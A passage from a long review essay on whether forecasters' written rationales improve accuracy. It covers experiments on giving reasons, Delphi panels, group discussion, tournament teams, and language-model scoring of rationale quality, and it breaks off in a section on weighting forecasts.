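Some evidence also suggests that giving reasons makes people pick the wrong outcome more often. In *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, Adams describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) with self-described basketball experts, who predicted the eight games in one round of the US college championship in 1995 and again in 1996. Halberstadt and Levine told one group to analyze each game and list three reasons for their prediction, and told the other to go with their gut and avoid analysis. The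 people who gave reasons picked 65.2% of the winners and the others 70.4%, a statistically significant difference. The teams that bookmakers favored won 78.1% of the time, so both groups would have done better by always picking the favorite.

A gap of 5.2 percentage points is less than one game in 16, and a few surprising results could have produced it. Langbehn (2023), *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, tried to replicate the finding. Across five experiments, people who relied on gut feeling were neither more accurate nor more confident than people who reasoned. Although this is a master's thesis, its five failed replications outweigh a single positive result based on so few games.

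Halberstadt and Levine suggested two explanations for their result. Experts may predict games automatically, so that thinking about it gets in the way, or listing reasons may bring specific facts to mind, such as an injured player, and lead people to neglect the teams' past records. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, a much larger project with 19 experiments, 10,895 people and 724 professional games, supports the second explanation. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting the winner. Those details came to mind more easily afterwards, and people gave less weight to information that better predicted who would win. Thinking too hard did not explain the effect. These people were predicting details, not giving reasons, but a rationale full of vivid details could easily have the same effect.

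### Reasons against one's own answer

If explaining an answer makes people too sure of it, they might do better to argue against it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this with general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that they were right.

In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was. Without listing reasons, they gave an average probability of 72% and were right 63% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. After listing reasons, their average probability was 70% and they were right 67% of the time, which reduced their overconfidence to 3 points. Their Brier score, on the ordinary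 scale, improved from 0.246 to 0.209.

The second experiment tested which reasons had helped. Two hundred people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. The table compares their answers with those they gave without writing reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right.

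| Reasons requested | Overconfidence, without → with reasons | Calibration error, without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Supporting reasons made almost no difference, presumably because people already think of them unprompted. Contradicting reasons produced the only statistically significant improvement in calibration. But calibration error fell by the same amount, 0.006, among people who wrote one reason of each kind, so the data hardly show that adding a supporting reason spoils the effect. Koriat and colleagues did notice that when people wrote both, the contrary reason was often just a qualification of the supporting one. They also had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group, who had written mostly supporting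 reasons despite the instructions. (Including them didn't change the result.)

It is unclear whether giving reasons against their own answers improves people's judgment or only lowers their stated confidence. *Categorical Confidence* (1983) raises the second possibility, because asking people why they might be wrong strongly hints that they are too confident. In the first experiment, better calibration accounted for slightly less than half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from more correct answers and a clearer difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A hint to be less confident would not produce these changes, but neither was statistically significant.

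The technique has also failed on real forecasts. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) describes lawyers who predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. Asking some of them for reasons why they might not did not improve their calibration. Lawyers have a stake in their cases and probably a ready reply to every objection, whereas people answering a trivia question about the Sabines have little stake in the answer.

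### When writing reasons is likely to help

The audience affects how hard people think. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always changes how people make decisions, but not always for the better, and one risk is that they adopt the views of whoever will judge them. In one experiment, Indiana University basketball fans forecast a game against Michigan while expecting to discuss it with another fan. Their forecasts were least biased toward Indiana when they did not know which team the other fan supported, and so could not tailor their reasons to that person. Karvetski and colleagues found that human raters in the ACE tournament favored longer rationales, so a forecaster who knows this and wants a high rating has a reason to write more, whether or not it improves the forecast.

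The effect also depends on what the instructions ask for. "Explain your forecast" invites people to defend a number, and in these experiments it made no difference at best. Asking for the strongest reasons on the other side did better in the laboratory, though the results for the lawyers are a reason not to expect much from it. A thorough search for reasons on both sides, before committing to an answer, had the largest effect, but it took about three minutes per question. Koriat and colleagues also tried a shorter version, in which 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing. It did not help, so giving reasons before the number is evidently not enough by itself.

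Feedback is probably the most important difference in the tournament experiment. Someone who writes "the coalition has a majority, so the budget will pass" and then sees a bad score can learn that a majority is weaker evidence than they thought, whereas someone who sees only a rating of their rationale learns what raters like. But feedback isn't necessary for every benefit, since the people who answered general-knowledge questions improved without it.

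There is only weak evidence that giving reasons harms intuitive judgments by leading people to replace a good hunch with a worse theory they can put into words. Psychologists have often supposed this, and it would explain the basketball result. Besides Langbehn's five experiments, there is a laboratory study in Berlin in which 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features combined in a complicated way, so people did better by remembering similar bugs than by working out a rule. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 practice estimates well enough for a stranger to reproduce them. By the end, it was as accurate as the groups that did not have to explain, and it was only slightly less confident about the estimates it had to explain. However, participants saw the right answer after every practice estimate, which may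 have protected them from forming bad theories.

Thinking of contrary reasons could improve individuals' forecasts but make a crowd's aggregate forecast worse. If several people with separate evidence all say 80%, the best aggregate is above 80%. If each of them then thinks of an objection and drops to 75%, the mean moves further from the best aggregate, even if most of them were overconfident on other questions. An aggregator could correct for this by extremizing more, but would have to know how far the exercise had lowered people's forecasts. Koriat and colleagues did not combine their participants' answers, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

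For AI systems, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Koriat and colleagues note that they couldn't prevent people from privately choosing an answer before listing their reasons. Similarly, a language model's reasons can influence its probability only if it generates them first, and even then they may not. A model also has no reputation with its readers to protect, and it doesn't improve over a season of forecasts unless its developers retrain it or give it its past results. Researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether the reasoning changes its forecast.

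## Experiments in which people read each other's reasons

Forecasters who read each other's rationales before settling on their own forecasts may learn from them, but they may also just move toward the majority, which they could do by seeing only the others' numerical forecasts. To measure what the reasons add, an experiment has to compare people who see only each other's numbers with people who also see the reasons. Few experiments do this. Most compare people who discuss a question with people who work alone, so any benefit could come from the numbers, the reasons or both.

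### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure for exchanging written reasons is the Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s for military forecasting. It is meant to give the benefits of a committee without letting one member dominate or making the others feel they have to agree. A typical Delphi works like this:

1. Each member of a panel answers the question privately and may add reasons.
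2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, such as the median and the range, sometimes with the reasons.
3. Each member reads the summary and either revises their answer or keeps it.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing much, then combines them into one forecast.

According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, two or three rounds are usually enough, and the final forecast usually gives every expert equal weight.

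Panels tend to agree more after each round, but they aren't necessarily getting closer to the truth. Bolger and Wright (2011) point out in *Improving the Delphi process* that a panel improves only if the members who are further from the truth change their answers more than those who are closer. Suppose four people give an event 20%, 30%, 30% and 60%, and the evidence supports 60%. If the first three read the fourth person's reasons and move to 50%, the mean rises from 35% to 52.5%. If the fourth person gives in and says 30%, the mean falls to 27.5%. The panel agrees more closely in both cases. When the feedback contains only numbers, the fourth person learns that nobody agrees, and the others never learn why they should reconsider. Belton, Wright and colleagues note in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that agreement can even increase without anyone changing their mind, because people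 with dissenting views are more likely to drop out.

A 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi panels were usually more accurate than both averages of independent estimates and ordinary discussion groups. Early panels often exchanged only statistics, so this is weak evidence about the effect of sharing reasons. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) describes two experiments that varied the feedback. In one, Best (1974) gave one panel statistics and another panel statistics with reasons, and the panel with reasons was more accurate. In the other, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that statistics and arguments each improved accuracy compared with no feedback.

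Rowe and Wright had also compared statistics with reasons in 1996, although the people who read reasons did not see any averages. They changed their forecasts less often than people who saw statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. This is consistent with people using reasons to judge whether others are right. Still, the evidence is limited and old, and newer work doesn't always measure accuracy. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* compared real experts who received only rationales with others who also received summary statistics. It measured drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement, none of which shows whether the experts' answers got better.

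### Reasons that change few minds

A larger recent experiment gave less encouraging results. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether the US and China would resume trade talks. Each person answered, gave a reason and stated their confidence. The researchers then showed each participant 6 to 18 answers with reasons, collected beforehand from other people. In every case, two thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's own. Someone who expected no trade talks might read that both countries were losing money on the stock exchanges and had to talk.

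Even with this two-to-one majority against them, people changed at most about one answer in ten. They switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so accuracy did not improve overall. On one question the changes made the answers considerably worse. The trained forecasters who read rationales in the ACE tournament's accountability experiment changed their forecasts about as rarely, but their changes were mostly improvements.

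Everyone in the 2023 experiment saw reasons, so the experiment can't show whether numbers alone would have done as well. It does give some evidence on whether people respond to the content of the reasons. For each side, half the participants saw a single argument repeated in different words, and the other half saw three different arguments. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, an ideal reader counts a repeated argument only once, so three different arguments should have more influence than one. But Bolger and colleagues found that, overall, people were no more likely to change their answers when they saw three different arguments.

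This is weak evidence that readers ignore content, because the yes-or-no answers don't show changes in confidence. Someone who went from 90% sure of "yes" to 60% sure would count as not having moved. Most people were also right from the start on eight of the ten questions, which left less room to improve, although at least a fifth were wrong on nine of the ten.

The problem seems more likely to have been that people gave their own opinions too much weight than that they had too much to read. Psychologists have often found this overweighting in experiments on advice. Belton and colleagues, reporting on the same experiment, found that participants rated its workload at 53 out of 100, about the same as people in other studies rate ordinary computer tasks. Simulating a larger panel did not raise the rating. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-mindedness changed their answers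 more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than other people's.

Paying people to persuade each other does not necessarily help either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Over several months, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, wrote rationales, debated in teams and could earn money for persuading others. They exchanged millions of words, but the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts hardly moved closer together. At the end, the median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute later had a smaller group of AI skeptics and people concerned about AI spend weeks on this disagreement. The skeptics' median probability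 of an AI catastrophe this century rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so one side may have been right not to change its forecasts. The participants may also have disagreed less about the evidence than about their starting assumptions, such as how seriously to take an argument about something that has never happened. Rationales can reveal such a disagreement without resolving it, but when questions resolve within months, forecasters can find out whose assumptions lead to accurate forecasts.

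### Better individuals, worse averages

When people do change their minds, their individual forecasts can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. This is because averaging cancels most of the error that differs from person to person, but not the error that people share.

The table gives invented average squared errors, in arbitrary units, for a panel of ten. A single member's error is the shared part plus the private part, and the error of the panel's mean is the shared part plus one tenth of the private part.

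| | Shared error | Private error | Single member | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 4 | 12 | 16 | 5.2 |
| After a misleading argument wins everyone over | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| After a sound argument wins everyone over | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.3 |

Whichever argument persuades the members, they agree more and each becomes more accurate on average. But the misleading argument makes the panel's mean less accurate, because the members improved by reducing their private errors, most of which averaging would have cancelled anyway.

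Experiments in which people exchange only numbers show that such a loss is possible but not inevitable. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had groups of twelve estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in one year. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) reports that people in this experiment who learned their group's average became individually more accurate, but their answers became less diverse and several measures of the crowd's wisdom got worse. In a 2017 experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, people also saw only an average of others' answers. In some networks, the gain in individual accuracy more than made up for the lost diversity.

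### Discussion compared with working alone

Discussion seems to help more reliably than these exchanges of numbers, at least on factual questions. Gürçay and colleagues asked students 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Some worked alone and answered twice. Others, in groups of eight to ten, saw each other's first answers, chatted online for 90 seconds and then answered again. The researchers paid some groups for individual accuracy and others for the accuracy of the group's median.

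In both kinds of group, people's second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while people working alone did not improve significantly on any. For the height of the tallest building, for example, the median error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet in the groups paid for individual accuracy and from 2,093 to 948 feet in the other groups. Among people working alone, it fell only from 1,770 to 1,673 feet. Discussion also narrowed the range of answers on more than 80% of the questions. These results are for individuals, so they don't show whether the average answer also improved.

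They also don't show that the reasons mattered, because the groups saw each other's numbers and the people working alone did not. The researchers' own model of how people revise contains no arguments at all:

revised estimate = (c/n) × own estimate + (1 − c/n) × group median

Here n is the size of the group and c is the number of members the person expects to outperform. Someone in a group of ten who expects to outperform four others puts 40% weight on their own estimate and 60% on the median. If people revise like this, a table of estimates would have helped them as much as the chat did.

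Another result is harder to explain by numbers alone. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, ran an experiment with 5,180 people in the audience of a live event. Everyone answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

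The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of the initial answers of all 1,400 people in the groups with complete data. Individual errors almost entirely cancel out in an average of 1,400 people, so the discussions must have reduced errors that the whole crowd shared. Group members could not have done that just by moving their answers closer together. Having a second try doesn't explain the improvement either, because on questions the groups had not discussed, second answers lowered the error of the average by less than 3%.

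After the discussions, answers within each group were closer together, but the groups' averages were further apart. The groups therefore made partly different errors, which tended to cancel out when the researchers combined answers from different groups. Averaging the answers of people who had each been in a different group gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of people's answers from fewer groups. This suggests that a forecasting website would get more accurate forecasts by having people discuss in many small groups and averaging across them than by having everyone discuss in one large group.

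To study how the groups reached their answers, Navajas and colleagues also applied seven formulas to the members' initial estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than the results of all seven, so the groups were probably doing more than combining numbers. In a follow-up with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done, giving it 7.7 out of 10. These results suggest that the groups reasoned together, but people may like to think they did, and neither experiment had groups that exchanged only numbers.

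Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, notes that one minute is a short time for five people to discuss anything, and would like another team to replicate the result. Later experiments have found the same advantage for small groups, including one by Dezecache and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted future events. In an older study of real forecasts, *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), work groups forecast sales using four procedures, including Delphi and discussion to consensus. All four procedures produced more accurate forecasts than the average of the members' initial forecasts.

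Mercier and Claidière tested whether larger discussions lose more diversity, using 1,958 visitors to science festivals in 11 French towns, in groups averaging about 60. People sat in a grid, thought about one problem in silence for several minutes and then talked with their neighbors for ten, writing down an answer every minute. On two factual questions, one about the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, discussion made individuals more accurate and either improved the average or left it unchanged. That eases the concern about lost diversity, but again no group exchanged numbers without talking.

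### Numbers compared with reasons

An earlier experiment by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) comes closer to the right comparison. Groups of 11 to 25 people worked on logical or mathematical problems. After five minutes alone, some could talk with their neighbors, while others could only see their neighbors' answers. Those who talked improved faster. The number of groups in which most members had the right answer rose from 3 of 12 before the discussion to all 12 afterwards.

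One puzzle that Mercier and Claidière used shows why reasons matter on such problems. A candy and a baguette cost €1.10 together, and the baguette costs €1 more than the candy. Many people say the candy costs 10 cents. If six neighbors have written 10 and one has written 5, following the majority gives the wrong answer. But the one who wrote 5 can point out that if the candy cost 10 cents, the baguette would cost €1.10 and the total would be €1.20. The others can check this arithmetic themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word for the answer.

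Forecasters can hardly ever prove a point so conclusively. Someone who notices that the deadline is a month earlier than everybody thinks can show the others the question's wording, much as in the baguette puzzle. But a forecaster who thinks a government will fall can only offer considerations that the others may weigh differently. We should therefore expect reasons to help most where they correct a clear mistake or supply a fact that others can check. Mercier and Claidière also cite experiments by Minson, Liberman and colleagues in which discussion improved accuracy substantially more than just seeing someone else's opinion did.

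The most relevant new evidence is in Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*. They divided 240 people into 60 chat groups of four, which estimated quantities after watching a short instructional video. The researchers told half the groups to share their initial estimates and combine them however they liked, and the other half to break the problem into parts and calculate a new answer. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group might compare it to a building of 100 floors, each about 3.5 meters high, and arrive at 350 meters.

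The groups that reasoned the problem through had less error, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). If errors followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen reasoning group would be more accurate than a randomly chosen numbers group about 57% of the time. The reasoning groups did not need to share their first estimates, so the experiment does not test the effect of adding reasons to shared numbers. The video also taught those groups a method of estimation, so some of the benefit may have come from the method rather than from hearing each other's reasons.

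The researchers tried to separate the two in another experiment with 160 people. Half used the method in groups of four, and half used it alone, typing their calculations into an empty chat window. Working through a question alone improved people's answers, but doing so in a group improved them more. Pooling numbers could still explain part of the groups' advantage, though. Four people who compare calculations can correct each other's reasoning, but they can also just settle on a middle figure, which would usually be more accurate than one person's result.

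Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also recorded 125 groups that received no instructions on how to reach agreement. Answers tended to be more accurate when groups did more step-by-step estimation and less accurate when they mainly combined their initial numbers, though both correlations with the size of the error were weak (−0.20 and 0.16). The groups that reasoned more had not been more accurate before they talked, so the difference was not simply due to better members. The number of words in a conversation did not significantly predict its accuracy.

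### Teams in the ACE tournament

All these experiments were short, and most used questions with known answers. The Good Judgment Project tested discussion on real forecasts over many months. In the first year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, it randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone, some to work alone but see how others had forecast, and some to work in teams that discussed questions on a private online forum. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the teams were the most accurate.

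Some of the volunteers saw numbers without discussion, which gives the tournament a comparison group that the laboratory studies mostly lack. But the teams differed from this group in more than the reasons they exchanged. Team members could divide up the research, send each other news and remind each other to return to old questions, and their colleagues would notice if they stopped contributing. Forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate throughout the tournament, so a team whose members only encouraged each other to update might have improved a good deal without reading each other's arguments.

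Random assignment shows that being in a team helped, but not which part of it helped. To isolate the effect of the rationales, the project would have needed teams with the same forum, news links and reminders whose members could see each other's forecasts but not their reasons. Superforecaster teams need little extremizing, which suggests that their members exchanged information. But sharing news articles could have the same effect, and a link to an article is only a small part of a rationale.

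### Who persuades whom

Whether a discussion helps also depends on who changes their mind. In *Wise Teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions in which 211 teams estimated quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Discussion sometimes produced more accurate answers than averaging the members' initial answers, and sometimes less accurate ones. Participants nearly always expected it to make their answers more accurate.

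Discussion was more likely to help when the members who knew more were also more confident. The researchers explain this by suggesting that groups tend to listen to their most confident members. Suppose one person in a group of three has an error of 5 and the other two have errors of 20 in the same direction, so the group's average is off by 15. If the accurate person is the most confident and the others move halfway toward that answer, their errors fall to 12.5 and the group's average is off by 10. If one of the others is the most confident and the accurate person moves halfway toward their answer, the group's average is off by 17.5.

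In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) offer a related explanation for why studies disagree about whether open discussion is better than a controlled exchange of numbers. In a conversation, some people have much more influence than others, even if nobody is formally in charge. A procedure that sends everyone the same average gives each person's answer equal influence on that average. Unequal influence helps if it pulls the group's average toward the truth and hurts if it pulls the average away, so which format is better depends on who has the influence and how the group's answers were distributed before anyone spoke.

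Written rationales could reduce the influence of confidence, since people who read each other's reasons anonymously can't hear a firm tone or see who is senior. Bolger and Wright warn that a panelist's stated confidence may signal status rather than expertise, and they recommend asking for detailed reasons to give readers something better to judge by. This would help only if readers can recognize good reasons. In the experiment by Bolger and colleagues, reading reasons did the most harm on a question where the arguments for the wrong answer persuaded more people than the arguments for the right one.

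## Tournament records: what the text predicts and whether weighting by it helps

Rationales can help a statistician weight forecasts only if good forecasters write differently from poor ones. Tournament archives are a good place to look for such differences because they hold hundreds of thousands of rationales on questions that resolved years ago.

### Counting words

Early studies analyzed word counts and grammar. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, used the wording of forecasters' comments to predict how highly other forecasters would rate them, how much they would change other people's forecasts, and whether they would make those forecasts more accurate. Wording predicted all three better than comment length did. Raters sometimes favored comments that were no more helpful than others, such as those that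 mentioned business dealings. The comments that improved forecasts had more complex sentences, with more words like "though" and "whereas".

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) found that better forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, used more tentative words, wrote more about the past than about the present or future, quoted more sources, and wrote "I" more than "they".

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, checked these findings on other tournaments and added another cue, the use of a comparison class, or set of similar past cases. One forecasting question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Only the second forecaster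 had a starting point for estimating how often launches happen. The researchers trained a program on 200 rationales, half of which used a comparison class, and it learned to recognize those that did from words such as "year", "average" and "between".

Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, those whose rationales used more comparison classes were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.18). In the ACE tournament, the correlation was 0.32. Weighing conflicting considerations also correlated with accuracy in both tournaments (0.20 in 2019 and 0.28 in ACE). The other cues were less dependable, with tentative words predicting accuracy only in 2019 and quotations only in ACE.

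In ACE's last season, forecasters also ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. These ticks predicted accuracy less well than the program's scores of the text, with a correlation of 0.15 compared with 0.33 for the scores that season.

### Sixty markers

A language model can look for a kind of reasoning itself, rather than the words that usually go with it. Karvetski and colleagues applied this idea in 2026 with sixty patterns called Explanation Quality Markers. Each marker has a name, a short description, and a prediction, fixed in advance, about whether it goes with better or worse forecasts. "Timing", predicted to go with better forecasts, means that the forecaster takes account of how much time is left. "Simplification Bias", predicted to go with worse ones, means "over-simplifying a complex forecasting dynamic into a simplistic viewpoint".

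The scoring works like this:

1. The researchers give a language model, GPT-4o, the question, its exact terms, the date, the forecaster's probability and the rationale, along with all sixty descriptions.
2. The model gives each marker a 0 if it is absent, a 1 if the evidence is partial or mixed, and a 2 if it is clearly present.
3. A regression turns the scores into a single number, the composite, by finding the weights that best predict accuracy. The method they use, LASSO, sets the weights of unhelpful markers to zero.

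The researchers split the questions into five groups and calculated the composites for each group using weights fitted on the other four, so a forecast's outcome never influenced its own composite.

Many of the ACE rationales were stock phrases that forecasters picked from a menu, and "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers scored only the first rationale each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, which cost about $400 to score. Half had 35 words or fewer. About 77% gave a cause for what the forecaster expected, but only 19% used statistics or past frequencies. Ten of the markers were too rare to analyze, including one for breaking a question into parts and estimating each separately.

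### What the markers predict

The composite had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured against the recent crowd median. A composite built the same way from 122 older text measures, including the comparison-class program, had a correlation of 0.06. For the accuracy of forecasters over a whole season, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39, respectively. Among the markers with a clear relationship to accuracy, the relationship was in the predicted direction for 21 of 23 in single forecasts and 34 of 36 in forecasters.

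A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.51 for about 26%. Luck explains much of the difference, because it strongly affects the score of a single forecast but partly averages out over a season.

To see how useful these correlations are, Karvetski and colleagues compared the composite with other things an organizer might know about a forecaster. They fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next. The table gives the average correlations with accuracy.

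| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of the markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Composite of older text measures | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Track record is clearly the best way to identify good forecasters, but it takes a season to build up. The markers can be used on the first day, and for a single forecast they are slightly more informative than the forecaster's past accuracy.

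They are much better at identifying bad rationales than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite, the lowest group's Brier scores averaged 0.13 worse than the crowd median's. In the third-lowest group, the gap was 0.04. Above that, accuracy hardly changed, with a gain of 0.01 across the middle third and 0.02 across the top third. When forecasters were compared over a season, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, but the largest gain was again at the bottom.

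Much of this signal may not be about reasoning. The marker with the largest positive weight, "Forecast and Rationale Align", measures whether the text matches the number. Someone who writes "very unlikely" and enters 60% has probably made a mistake. Catching such mistakes is useful, but it has little to do with how well the forecaster thought about the question. "Extreme Confidence" has the largest negative weight. The model saw each forecaster's probability when it scored the text, so a forecast of 99% may have made the wording seem more confident. The researchers don't report a version in which the model saw only the text, and such a version might well do worse.

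The scores also depend on how the researchers prompt for them. Scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a marker was present, and shuffling the list of markers made little difference. But when the researchers had GPT-4o score one marker at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, it scored 497 as having a clear mismatch between text and number. GPT-4o evidently uses the scale sensibly only when the prompt includes the other markers.

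### What human raters reward

The composite predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts better than people's ratings of the rationales did. Karvetski and colleagues compared the two on 5,190 rationales that other forecasters had rated from 1 to 5 for the accountability experiment. The average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, and the composite, with weights fitted on earlier seasons, had a correlation of 0.23. For the 141 forecasters with enough rated rationales, the correlations with accuracy over the season were 0.40 for ratings and 0.50 for the composite, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

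The raters mostly rewarded length and facts. Ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count) and at 0.64 with the marker for verifiable facts. Length was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of these forecasts (−0.03). Extreme confidence, the most informative warning sign in the text, barely affected the ratings after controlling for length and the other markers.

Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the weak result. Two raters' scores for the same rationales correlated at only 0.33, but each rationale had about eleven ratings, and averaging them removes most of the noise. By a standard formula, the average of eleven ratings would correlate at about 0.84 with the average from another eleven raters. So the raters as a group judged the quality of rationales fairly consistently, but their judgments had little to do with accuracy.

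The comparison puts the raters at a disadvantage in two ways. They did not see the forecaster's probability, so they couldn't notice when it failed to match the text, and that mismatch was the strongest predictor in the composite. They were also rating how useful a rationale was and how well it followed the project's training guidelines, rather than guessing whether the forecast was right. Someone who links to an obscure court ruling but misreads it has written a useful rationale for a bad forecast. A high rating may be correct for a reader looking for information, but it isn't a good reason for an aggregator to give the author's probability more weight.

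### New forecasters and new questions

GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of the ACE questions, which resolved between 2011 and 2015. That could have biased the model's assessments against the reasoning behind wrong forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the formula, with its ACE weights unchanged, to a separate experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Its participants gave ranges for unknown quantities instead of probabilities of events.

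| Correlation with accuracy | Composite | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, ACE | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Single forecasts, 2025 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Forecasters, ACE | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Forecasters, 2025 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The composite still performed well, so memory of the outcomes was probably not the main reason for its success. But for single forecasts, human ratings now did slightly better than the composite, a statistically significant difference with 42,809 rationales, possibly because these raters answered a different question about how much the rationale helped them revise their own forecast. They still tended to rate longer rationales higher, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and rating.

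In 2025, the ratings and the composite seem to have reflected partly different things, since the correlation between them was only 0.26. These three correlations imply that the best weighted combination of the two would have a correlation of about 0.22 with accuracy, compared with 0.19 for ratings alone. The same calculation for the ACE forecasts gives 0.23, no better than the composite by itself. The value of paying people to rate rationales therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked.

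### Choosing forecasts by their text

If the text predicts accuracy, an aggregator should be able to use it. Karvetski and colleagues tested this on the first thirty forecasts on each question, using only questions where all thirty arrived within two weeks. They ranked the forecasts by one indicator at a time and kept the top twenty or the top ten. They then compared the Brier score of this smaller group's mean or median with that of the mean or median of all thirty.

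Ranking forecasters by their accuracy in the previous season gave some of the clearest improvements, as did ranking them by the usual quality of their rationales, measured by averaging the marker scores over the season. Ranking each forecast by its own rationale did little, especially when the researchers took the median rather than the mean. The median of all thirty forecasts was generally better than the mean, and fewer selection rules improved on it. The results were similar when the researchers changed how active a forecaster had to be for inclusion.

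This result should be encouraging for anyone who has regular contributors but no outcomes to score them by yet. But the test slightly favors rationales, because the average covers the whole season and so includes rationales written after the forecasts being combined. In the first weeks of a live tournament, an organizer would have only a handful of texts per person. The researchers also ranked by one indicator at a time, so we can't tell from this test whether rationales add anything once the organizer has a track record.

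### Why a sign of accuracy may not help the aggregate

The failure of the single-forecast scores is surprising, because the text of a forecast was the best predictor of that forecast's accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the forecaster's past accuracy and 0.11 for the usual quality of the forecaster's rationales. Yet the two weaker predictors improved the aggregate more when used as weights.

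Part of the explanation is that most of the forecasts the text would remove already have little effect on the median. Suppose nine people give an event 5%, 10%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 70%, 75%, 75% and 80%, and the two lowest have terrible rationales. Dropping those two raises the mean from 57% to 71%, and if the event happens, the mean's Brier score improves from 0.19 to 0.09. The median is 70% either way. Karvetski and colleagues offer this explanation, and it fits the finding that the markers mainly identify the worst rationales. Among the other forecasts, ranking by text is not much better than choosing at random.

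Dropping forecasts also leaves fewer of them to cancel each other's errors. Like the earlier panel example, the table uses invented figures and splits the error into shared and private parts.

| Forecasts in the mean | Shared error | Private error | Average individual | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirty | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Ten with smaller private errors | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Ten who partly avoid the shared error | 3 | 12 | 15 | 4.2 |

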